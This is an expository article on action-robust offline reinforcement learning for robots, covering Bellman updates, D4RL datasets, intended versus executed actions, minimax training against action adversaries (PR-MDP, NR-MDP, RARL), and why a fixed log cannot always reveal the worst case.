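# Action-robust offline reinforcement learning: learning from fixed data when executed actions differ from intended ones

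## What does it mean to learn an action-robust policy from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act in a sequence of situations. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset of past experience, without trying any actions during training. An action-robust policy is a rule for acting that keeps working when the action it outputs differs from the action that takes effect, as happens when a robot's motor has weakened or somebody shoves the robot. Action-robust offline reinforcement learning aims to learn such a policy from a fixed dataset.

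### Values and the Bellman update

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. For a walking robot, the state $s$ might list joint angles and velocities, and the action $a$ the torque for each motor. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ represent the physics by giving the chance of each next state $s'$ when action $a$ takes effect in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number, typically forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state or, if it is deterministic, a single action $\pi(s)$.

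The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these weighted rewards, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms get there through a Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from executing $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and practitioners call the network that estimates it the critic. For a deterministic policy the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

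$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Learning algorithms turn this equation into an update. Suppose that in one recorded step the robot applied a torque of 1.0, earned a reward of 2 and arrived in $s'$. If the critic values the policy's next action in $s'$ at 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target for the recorded action is $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$. If the critic currently values the recorded action at 8, an update with a step size of 0.1 moves that estimate towards 11, to 8.3. Repeated updates carry information about late rewards back to the actions that led to them. The reward of 2 was measured, but the value of 10 is the critic's own estimate for an action that the robot may never have taken in $s'$.

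### Learning from a log

An offline algorithm learns only from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, whereas an online algorithm can act, in a simulator or on hardware, and observe the results. The policy that produced the transitions is called the behaviour policy. It may be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several, and it may be unknown. Offline learning is useful in places like hospitals and roads, where trial and error is dangerous.

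An online learner that overrates some torque will sooner or later apply it, fall over and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't correct the mistake this way because it collects no new data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, uses the term *distribution shift* for the underlying problem, in which the learned policy meets state-action pairs that the dataset represents poorly. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the state-action pairs that a given policy, under given disturbances, would produce. For example, a million steps of excellent walking include almost no stumbling, so they provide poor coverage for a policy whose disturbances make it stumble. An out-of-distribution (OOD) transition is a state, executed action and next state that the dataset does not contain or barely covers.

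Most experiments use data from D4RL, a public benchmark (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator that is used only to score the finished policy. Fu and colleagues chose simulated tasks because scoring a policy from real-world logs alone is still unreliable. Simulators also help in studying action robustness, because researchers can disturb the policy's actions at test time.

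The D4RL datasets for walking robots come in grades:

- *Random* data come from an untrained policy.
- *Medium* data come from a policy whose online training Fu and colleagues stopped early.
- *Medium-replay* data are everything that the medium policy experienced on its way to that level.
- *Expert* data come from a fully trained policy.
- *Medium-expert* data mix expert and medium data in equal parts.

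*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) puts "medium" at about a third of expert performance, while *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) puts it at about half. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the 2023 paper lists 1,000 expert trajectories with an average return of about 10,656 and 202 medium-replay trajectories averaging about 3,093. Datasets with higher returns often cover a narrower range of states. A replay set includes the falls and recoveries of a policy that was still learning, and a robot with a bad motor may well end up in states like those.

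### Intended and executed actions

If a robot's policy outputs a knee torque of 1.0 but the worn knee motor delivers only 70% of it, the intended action is 1.0 and the executed action, $\tilde a$, is 0.7. The reward is $r(s, 0.7)$ and the next state follows $P(\cdot \mid s, 0.7)$, because only the torque that reaches the joint affects the robot's motion. Any change from the intended action to the executed one, random or adversarial, is an action perturbation.

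*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) models this fault by multiplying each joint's command by a "health" value between 0 and 1. The mildest of the four degraded values it tests is 0.7. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) writes the executed action as $\tilde a = a + \delta \odot a$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With each entry of $\delta$ between −0.3 and 0.3, a joint delivers between 70% and 130% of its command.

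If the controller knows that the motor is at 70%, it can compensate by commanding 1.0/0.7, or about 1.43, provided the motor accepts a command that large. If commands stop at 1.0, the policy can get at most 0.7 from that knee, and the robot has to walk differently, perhaps by relying more on its other joints. If the controller also does not know the motor's condition, one way of walking has to do tolerably well across the range of possible faults.

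In real motors, the same command can produce a weaker, later or noisier motion. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) lists the ordinary causes: motors heat up, current saturates near contact, and voltage sags under load. Even working hardware does not execute commands exactly. *HWAM* (2026) compares commanded joint positions with the positions reached one step later, and reports an average gap of 4.42 degrees on a mobile humanoid and 0.65 degrees on a stationary two-armed robot. Much of that gap is presumably routine tracking error rather than a fault.

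Perturbations also differ in their timing. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) formalised two cases. In the PR-MDP, an adversary's action occasionally replaces the agent's, which resembles a sudden push. In the NR-MDP, the executed action is always a blend of the agent's and the adversary's actions, which resembles a constant interfering force.

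### Sensor errors, changed dynamics and corrupted data

"Robust" has several other meanings in this literature, and most robust offline work concerns one of those.

With a sensor error, the policy receives a wrong reading of the state, but the robot carries out the chosen action as intended. The true state has hardly changed, so a sensible defence is to train the policy so that small changes in its input produce small changes in its output. This does little for a robot with a weak knee, because the policy received the correct input and chose an action that would have been right for a healthy robot.

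When the dynamics change, the same state and executed action lead to a different next state, for example because the torso is heavier or the floor more slippery. The distinction between dynamics shifts and action perturbations is partly a matter of convention. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, defines an action shift as a change to the command before it reaches the machine, but counts scaled actuator gear, which makes a motor stronger or weaker, as a dynamics shift. A knee motor at 70% strength could be classed as either. Tessler and colleagues prove that their sudden-push model is a special case of a robust MDP, a decision process whose transition probabilities may be any member of a stated set.

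The distinction matters in practice, though, when all you have is a log. An action perturbation leaves $P$ unchanged, so if the dataset contains a step in which a healthy robot executed a torque of 0.7 in the same state, that step is direct evidence of what will happen when the weak motor produces that torque. A wet floor changes $P$, so steps recorded on a dry floor are not direct evidence of what will happen on a wet one.

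Corrupted training data are also a separate problem, because the errors are in the log and the deployed robot may work correctly. In their 2024 paper, Ayabe and colleagues call resistance to such errors training-time robustness. Action robustness is a form of what they call testing-time robustness, the ability to cope when deployment differs from training.

Of the eight robust offline methods in *RobustRLlib*, five target dynamics, two target observations, one targets changes in the scene or task, and none targets actions. This count is weak evidence on its own, because the library includes only a selection of methods and none of its robust online methods targets actions either. But Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) describe the literature the same way in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. A typical recent example is *Dual-Robust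 Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), which tests its policies under altered kinematics, altered body shapes and adversarially chosen next states.

### Which action the log contains

A dataset's "action" column can hold different things. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) insists that recorded commands, measured motion and inferred actions remain distinguishable, but conventions vary. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond State-as-Action* that the robot dataset DROID keeps commands separate from measured states, while the training pipeline for BridgeData V2, another robot dataset, reconstructs arm actions from measured motion.

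They also show that the choice of action label can greatly affect performance. They trained policies on the same demonstrations, using either the operator's commands or the joint positions the robot reached as the target. On a cable-insertion task, policies trained on commands succeeded in 60.0% of trials, compared with 25.7% for those trained on positions. On a package-transfer task, where contact seldom held the arm back, both reached 80%. These are imitation experiments, however, and a measured position is a consequence of the executed torque, not the torque itself.

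For reinforcement learning one can write the consequence down. Suppose the machine had noisy motors while it was collecting data, so that an intended action $a$ became $\tilde a$ with probability $N(\tilde a \mid s,a)$. If the log contains executed actions, every record is a clean sample of the physics, and the noise has even widened the coverage. If the log contains only intended actions, the next states follow a mixture:

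$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} N(\tilde a \mid s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)$$

A critic trained on records of intended actions estimates the value of *intending* $a$ on the machine that produced the data, averaged over that machine's noise. This estimate is suitable if the deployed machine has the same noise and only average performance matters. It does not give the worst-case value, and without further information we cannot tell which executed action led to each recorded outcome.

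Researchers in safe reinforcement learning face the same choice of which action to record, because a safety filter may replace the agent's action before it is executed. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes "naive" records, which pair the agent's proposed action with the outcome of the substituted one, from records that contain the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that stores both actions and trains its critic on the executed one.

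One large public log has built-in execution noise. It comes from *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) and contains the full training experience of agents on 60 Atari games with "sticky actions", a device from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action and ignoring the new one. This substitution happens inside the game, so the log stores the intended action.

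Suppose that in some position moving left is worth 10 and repeating the previous move to the right is worth 2. The value of "left" estimated from the log is then $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$. The correct value is 10 on a machine that never sticks, and 2 against an opponent who always blocks the new move. This mismatch between logged noise and later noise occurs in practice. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reports training on this log and then evaluating with sticky actions switched off.

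In the D4RL walking data, the simulated motors deliver what the policy commands, so intended and executed actions are the same in every record and there is no ambiguity between them. This also means the data contain no episodes in which a motor failed.

### The problem stated

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a set of perturbations, each of them a rule $\nu$ that turns an intended action into an executed one. For the weak motor, $\mathcal{U}$ could contain every way of scaling each joint's torque by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The goal, which Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto state in a slightly more compact form, is to find the policy that solves

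$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\tilde a_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, $\tilde a_t = \nu(s_t,a_t)$ and $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t,\tilde a_t)$.

The objective scores each candidate policy by its return under the perturbation in $\mathcal{U}$ that lowers that return most, and selects the policy with the highest score. A policy with a return of 100 without perturbation and 20 in the worst case therefore ranks below one with returns of 80 and 60.

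The designer has to choose a perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$ large enough to include the faults that will occur, but if it is too large, the policy may have to give up a lot of ordinary performance to protect against faults that won't occur. The designer must also decide whether a perturbation stays fixed for a whole episode, as a worn motor roughly does, or may change at every step. Perturbations that may change include fixed ones as a special case, so their worst case is at least as bad.

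In the offline setting, the algorithm must solve this problem using only $\mathcal{D}$, without sampling $P$. Because the designer specifies $\mathcal{U}$, the algorithm can compute which actions might be executed in place of any intended one. But it can learn where those actions lead only to the extent that $\mathcal{D}$ contains them or similar enough actions.

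## How does minimax training produce action-robust policies when a simulator is available?

In minimax training, a designer uses a simulator to train the agent's policy against an adversary, a second learned policy that disturbs the agent's actions. The adversary gains exactly what the agent loses, which makes this a two-player zero-sum game. The agent's updates raise the return and the adversary's lower it, so together they approximate the max-min objective.

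### Replaced actions and blended actions

Tessler and colleagues let the adversary choose from the same actions as the agent and limit its influence with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the PR-MDP, the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ takes over with probability $\alpha$, so the executed action follows the mixed policy

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(\tilde a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\tilde a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(\tilde a \mid s).$$

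In the NR-MDP, the agent draws $a$, the adversary draws $b$, and the robot executes their weighted average:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b.$$

Suppose a knee torque can range from −1 to 1, the agent outputs 1.0, the adversary outputs −1.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the PR-MDP, the knee receives 1.0 on about 90% of steps and −1.0 on the rest. In the NR-MDP, it receives 0.8 on every step. An NR-MDP adversary that always outputs the opposite of the agent's torque multiplies that torque by $1-2\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.15$ is enough to reproduce a motor at 70% strength.

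The Bellman equations show how the two problems differ. Let $Q(s,x)$ be the value of executing $x$ in $s$ when both players act optimally afterwards:

$$Q(s,x) = r(s,x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,x)}\big[v(s')\big]$$

In the PR-MDP, the value of a state is

$$v(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_{a} Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_{b} Q(s,b),$$

and in the NR-MDP it is

$$v(s) = \max_{p}\,\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p,\,b\sim q}\Big[Q\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)\Big],$$

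where $p$ and $q$ are probability distributions over actions.

In the PR-MDP equation, the agent's and adversary's choices appear in separate terms, so the agent's best action is the one with the highest $Q$, whatever the adversary does. A single action always attains that maximum, so an optimal deterministic policy exists. The adversary still affects the agent's behaviour because $v(s')$ includes the damage the adversary can do later. States in which one bad action causes a fall therefore have low values.

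In the NR-MDP, the executed action combines the agent's choice with the adversary's, and a predictable agent can be at a disadvantage. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state problem in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that always plays 1 faces an adversary that plays −1, and receives $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If the agent instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't know which way to push. The expected reward is then $0.9^2 + 0.1^2\,b^2$, where $b$ is the adversary's action. The adversary minimises this by playing $b = 0$, which gives the agent 0.81.

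The random policy's advantage depends on the adversary choosing before it sees the coin flip. The objective in the previous section lets the perturbation depend on the intended action, as a weak motor's does. A worst-case perturbation of that kind would push against whichever action came up and limit the agent to 0.64 again. Randomness also can't help where $Q$ is concave in the executed action, because randomizing over several actions is then no better than playing their mean. So the proposition shows that an NR-MDP may need a random policy, but not how often a walking robot would benefit from one.

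### Policy iteration against an adversary

For the PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm called Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration. It starts from any adversary policy and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy. From the agent's side the adversary is now part of the environment, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process and any standard solver will do.
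2. Compute the value $v_k$ of the resulting pair. Then, in every state, change the adversary's action to the one that minimises immediate reward plus discounted $v_k$ at the next state.

The second step is easy because the two choices can be made separately, so the adversary's problem is an ordinary minimisation. The algorithm stops when neither policy changes.

Suppose, for example, that a robot commits to one of two gaits. The fast gait earns a reward of 1.5 per step and the steady gait earns 1. The adversary, when it has control, can jerk a joint. A jerk during the fast gait makes the robot fall, after which it earns nothing, while a jerk during the steady gait loses only that step's reward. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.1, and let the adversary begin by harmlessly copying the agent. The fast gait is then worth 15 and the steady gait 10, so the agent picks the fast one. The adversary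 responds by jerking whenever it can. The fast gait is now worth about 7.1 and the steady gait 9, so the agent switches. The adversary cannot do better than this against the steady gait, so the algorithm stops.

The soft version replaces the adversary's full switch by a partial one. If $\bar\pi'$ is the policy that the second step above would have chosen, the new adversary is

$$\bar\pi_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k + \eta\,\bar\pi',$$

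with a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Tessler and colleagues prove that $\bar\pi'$ is also the policy that lies furthest along the downhill gradient of the value, so the soft version is a form of gradient descent, and $\eta = 1$ recovers the original algorithm. In the example with $\eta = 0.5$, the adversary at first jerks on only half of its turns. The fast gait is then worth 9.8 against 9.5 for the steady one, and the agent keeps running. After another round the adversary jerks on three quarters of its turns, the values are 8.3 and 9.25, and the agent switches.

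Their convergence theorem covers both versions:

$$\|v_k - v^*\|_\infty \le (1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1} - v^*\|_\infty$$

Here $v^*$ is the value when both players act optimally, and the norm is the largest error in any state. Since the factor is below 1, the values converge to $v^*$ from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 0.9 for $\eta = 1$ and 0.99 for $\eta = 0.1$, so halving the error takes at most 7 rounds in the first case and 69 in the second. The reason to accept a slower rate is that small steps should be less sensitive to errors in the values. Tessler and colleagues consider this reasonable but leave the error analysis to future work.

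The proof also shows that $v_k$ approaches $v^*$ from above. Each $v_k$ measures the agent against the current adversary, which has not yet found its best attack, so stopping early overestimates the agent's worst-case performance. In the example, the value after the first round is 15 for a gait whose worst case is 7.1.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and exact solutions at every step. It does not carry over directly to the NR-MDP, where the adversary's step is a small max-min problem. Tessler and colleagues still use the soft algorithm as a template for both formulations, though they call it a heuristic for the NR-MDP.

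### The deep version and its results

For simulated robots, the team adapted deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a deterministic policy network by following its critic's gradient. Their Action-Robust DDPG has an agent network $\mu$, an adversary network $\bar\mu$ and one critic. At each step, the simulator executes the replaced or blended action, plus exploration noise, and the algorithm stores the executed action with its reward and next state. The algorithm then takes $N$ gradient steps on the agent's network to raise the critic's estimate, updating the critic after each, and one step on the adversary's network to lower that estimate.

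The critic's target for a stored transition is, in the PR-MDP,

$$r + \gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s')) + \alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big]$$

and, in the NR-MDP,

$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\,(1-\alpha)\mu(s')+\alpha\bar\mu(s')\big).$$

In the previous section's example, the ordinary target was 11. If the adversary's action in the next state is worth 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the PR-MDP target is $2 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2) = 10.28$.

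Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they tried $\alpha$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with $N$ from 2 to 20 and three kinds of exploration noise. They trained each configuration with five random seeds, then tested it without the adversary on body masses absent from training. The PR-MDP did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP was often competitive, but its scores followed no clear pattern and could change radically with small changes in settings. For the remaining tests, they set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for both, with ten agent updates per adversary update in the PR-MDP and one in the NR-MDP.

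These settings were then tested on other MuJoCo robots, with varied masses and an increasing probability that a random action replaced the chosen one. In most domains, both methods beat ordinary DDPG under these disturbances. These tests measure resistance to random errors, which are usually milder than an adversary's.

Surprisingly, both methods also beat DDPG in most domains when nothing disturbed the robot. Tessler and colleagues suggest that training against an adversary acts as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting. Better exploration probably contributed too, since the PR-MDP beat the baseline on Hopper even without added exploration noise.

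Later experiments give reason to doubt that this gain is general. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, retested the 2019 methods against TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics. They also introduced OA-TD3, which has no adversary network. It trains an extra critic whose target uses the worst action within distance $\epsilon$ of the policy's next action, found by gradient descent on the critic. The table shows average returns without disturbance and under their strongest attack. For the 2019 methods, it gives the better of the two results in each case.

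| Task | TD3, undisturbed | PR/NR-MDP, undisturbed | OA-TD3, undisturbed | TD3, attacked | PR/NR-MDP, attacked | OA-TD3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

The older methods perform worse without disturbance on all four robots, and on two of them also under attack. This comparison doesn't refute the 2019 results, because a competing team ran it and TD3 is a stronger baseline than DDPG. But Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, found a similar loss with DDPG as the baseline. On a pole-balancing task without disturbance, the average cost was 0.61 for DDPG, 4.24 for the PR-MDP version and 8.17 for the NR-MDP version, both with $\alpha = 0.1$. Tessler and colleagues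 had themselves reported that the PR-MDP failed to match DDPG at pole balancing. OA-TD3's scores suggest that action robustness and good undisturbed performance are compatible, but the gain seems to depend on the task and the algorithm.

### Adversaries that apply forces

The 2019 work followed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which the adversary applies forces to the robot's body rather than changing its motor commands. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reasoned that a wrong mass or friction coefficient in a simulator has much the same effect as an unexpected force, so a policy that withstands forces chosen to disrupt it should also cope with wrong physics. Their adversary pushes on Hopper's foot, for example, or on HalfCheetah's torso and both feet.

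The agent and the adversary take turns learning, each for a block of iterations while the other is held fixed. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task this way and compared them with baseline policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. The RARL policies performed better against a newly trained adversary and under most changes of mass and friction. Without disturbances, the best RARL policies scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, versus 5,093 for the baseline, and 5,854 on Walker2d, versus 5,418. RARL scored slightly lower than the baseline on Hopper and on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot.

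A simulator lets the designer give such an adversary what Pinto and colleagues call "super-powers", including effects that no motor command could produce, such as a push on the torso. This makes RARL more general than the PR-MDP and NR-MDP, in which the adversary can only cause actions that the robot could have chosen itself.

### When the adversary is too strong

An agent learns very little from an adversary that can always knock the pole over, because every action leads to about the same bad return. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and Tessler and colleagues suggested that an overly strong adversary may be one reason their method failed at pole balancing. Performance also fell when Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the agent, although in theory the order in which the PR-MDP's players optimise makes no difference.

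The problem can also occur without neural networks. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that RARL's alternating updates can easily destabilise even systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which are among the simplest in control theory. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful attack is easier than learning a stable controller.

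In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated walker trained against an unrestrained adversary spent much of its training slumped and nearly motionless. They penalize their adversary when the walker is already close to falling, which keeps more of the experience near normal walking. They also found that an adversary makes the two critics in modern algorithms disagree more. These algorithms use the lower of the two estimates, so larger disagreements produce values that are too low, and they add a penalty on disagreement to counter this. Against newly trained adversaries, their method averaged 300 on the walker's running task, compared with 258 for RARL, but the standard deviations were about 50 over five seeds.

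Lee and Lee regulate the adversary through its objective. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), works with costs, so lower is better, and trains the two players on the ratio

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\big]}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $w_t$ is the adversary's force. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary climbs the gradient

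$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}.$$

If the adversary makes every force 10% larger, the denominator grows by 21%, so the adversary benefits only if the cost rises by more than 21%. The controller's update keeps its usual direction and changes only in size. In practice, the algorithm learns one critic for the cost and another for the squared force, and divides each by its average over the current batch.

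Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two balancing tasks with 20 seeds each. One was a double pendulum, where an episode ends if the pendulum falls. Without disturbance, CoDRA had a cost of 0.08, about a thirtieth of DDPG's. Under a constant sideways force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the five main baselines. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, it fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA, which did only marginally better than RARL. At forces up to 2, the best baseline was the one trained with random forces, but CoDRA's cost was still well below that baseline's.

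On the easier single pendulum, CoDRA's undisturbed cost of 1.91 was about three times that of DDPG and RARL, and RARL also did better under the largest force. On the double pendulum, CoDRA did worse than the PR-MDP when the upper link's mass was doubled and the lower link's was halved. The ratio resembles a criterion from robust control theory but has no formal guarantee. The tests used constant forces and changed masses, so they don't measure performance against a worst-case adversary or under disturbed actions. The results still support the narrower claim that restraining the adversary helps most where a single fall adds a large cost.

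### What the simulator supplies

In Action-Robust DDPG, the simulator only takes the executed action and returns the true reward and next state. The rest of training is computation on networks and stored transitions. The simulator's feedback is essential because training pushes both players toward actions where the critic's estimates are wrong.

The agent corrects overrated actions by trying them, like any online learner. The adversary does the same for disturbances that the critic wrongly rates as damaging. Suppose the critic values a certain jolt at 2, although the robot would recover and the true value is 8. The adversary will favour that jolt because of its low value, and the robot will recover in the simulator. If the critic's later values are right, the target is 8, and an update with a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate to 2.6. After ten such attempts the estimate is about 5.9, and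 the adversary will turn to something else that looks worse. The agent therefore doesn't go on giving up speed to guard against a harmless jolt.

Missed dangers are harder to correct. If the critic assigns a value of 8 to a damaging jolt whose true value is 2, the adversary won't choose it, and only exploration noise will reveal the mistake. An adversary can also settle on one kind of attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot walking east in an adversarial wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south can topple it. In their experiments, policies trained against a single NR-MDP-style adversary were highly exploitable by new adversaries. They address this by training several adversaries from different random starting points and drawing one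 for each episode.

The simulator also lets researchers find such weaknesses before deployment. Pinto and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversary needs fresh experience with that policy because an attack that defeats one gait may not affect another.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the adversary has to act in the simulator. They let the agent alone control the robot during data collection, but still used the adversary's actions in the critic's targets. The NR-MDP kept most of its gain, while the PR-MDP needed both the robust updates and the adversary's interventions. A plausible explanation is that the NR-MDP's blended action, with $\alpha = 0.1$, stays close to the agent's own action, where exploration noise supplies examples, while a PR-MDP adversary may choose any action in the range. OA-TD3 fits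 this explanation, since it also collects data without an adversary and guards only against actions near the policy's own. In all of these experiments, the agent kept collecting data throughout training, so the data changed with the policy.

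## Why can a fixed dataset not supply the worst case?

Without a simulator, a learner has direct evidence only about the executed actions in its log. Ordinary offline methods can usually work within this limit by choosing actions that the log covers well. An action-robust method can't rely on that, because it controls only the intended action, and the action the robot executes also depends on the disturbance.

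### How ordinary offline learning avoids missing actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains the usual solution using a bandit, a problem with one state and several actions whose rewards are noisy. A naive learner averages the recorded rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average. If a poor action has only three records, and all three rewards were high by chance, the learner may pick that action.

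A pessimistic learner instead computes a lower confidence bound $R^-(a)$ for each action, a number that the true mean reward $R(a)$ very probably exceeds, and picks the action with the highest bound. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.80 with a margin of 0.02, and a rarely tried one has an average of 0.95 with a margin of 0.5. The bounds are 0.78 and 0.45, so the learner picks the first action without needing an accurate estimate of the second.

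Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $a^*$ the best one. Since $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*)$,

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the uncertainty about the best action, $a^*$, so uncertainty about the other actions does not weaken the bound. The same inequality holds with any other action in place of $a^*$, so the learner does about as well as the best of the actions that have plenty of records.

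For longer tasks, Jiang and Xie measure coverage by the coefficient

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair and $d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. The coefficient is infinite if $\pi$ ever uses a pair that the data lack. Without pessimism, the standard guarantees need a finite coefficient for every candidate policy, which is called all-policy coverage. With pessimism, they need it only for the policy the learner wants to match, which is single-policy coverage. A log of good walking is therefore enough to learn good walking, even if it omits nearly everything else a robot could do.

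### A five-action illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A machine has one state and can execute actions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The policy may intend 1, 2 or 3, and a disturbance then adds −1, 0 or +1. The log contains many records of actions 0 to 3, with rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, and none of action 4. Two worlds are consistent with this log. In one, action 4 has a reward of 0.9, and in the other it breaks the machine and has a reward of −5.

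| Intended action | Possible executed actions | Worst case if action 4 is worth 0.9 | Worst case if action 4 is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.7 | −5 |

Without disturbances, this offline problem would be easy because all three intended actions are in the log, action 3 has the highest reward, and the value of action 4 doesn't matter. With disturbances, intending 3 can lead to executing 4, so the worst case of intending 3 is unknown even though action 3 is well recorded. The best choice is 3 in the first world and 2 in the second.

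More data of the same kind would not help. Both worlds produce any given log with the same probability, so any algorithm must behave the same way in both. If it picks 3, it loses 5.6 relative to the best choice in the second world, and if it picks 2, it loses 0.1 relative to the best choice in the first. Randomising hardly helps when the disturbance can depend on the intended action. The best mix picks 3 about 2% of the time, which reduces the larger loss from 0.1 to 0.098.

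Pessimism still gives a useful answer here. If the designer knows that no reward is below −5, a pessimistic learner intends action 2 and is guaranteed at least 0.6. The designer also doesn't need the exact value of action 4, because intending action 3 is better whenever that value is above 0.6.

Whether the learner can avoid the gap depends on which action is missing. If the log contained action 4 but not action 2, a disturbance could turn each of the three intended actions into 2, since $1+1$, $2+0$ and $3-1$ all equal 2. Every worst case would then be unknown, and a pessimistic learner would give all three choices the same score of −5. Ordinary offline learning would avoid action 2.

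A fixed dataset can't supply the worst case when it lacks particular executed actions. In the original illustration, the log contains no disturbances but still gives the exact worst case of intended action 2, because it includes ordinary executions of 1, 2 and 3. Ayabe and colleagues argue that one can't assess from offline datasets whether a policy will remain effective under perturbation, because these datasets typically contain only unperturbed actions. That is too strong as a general rule, and they themselves allow that a policy may become robust offline if the dataset already covers the actions needed to compensate.

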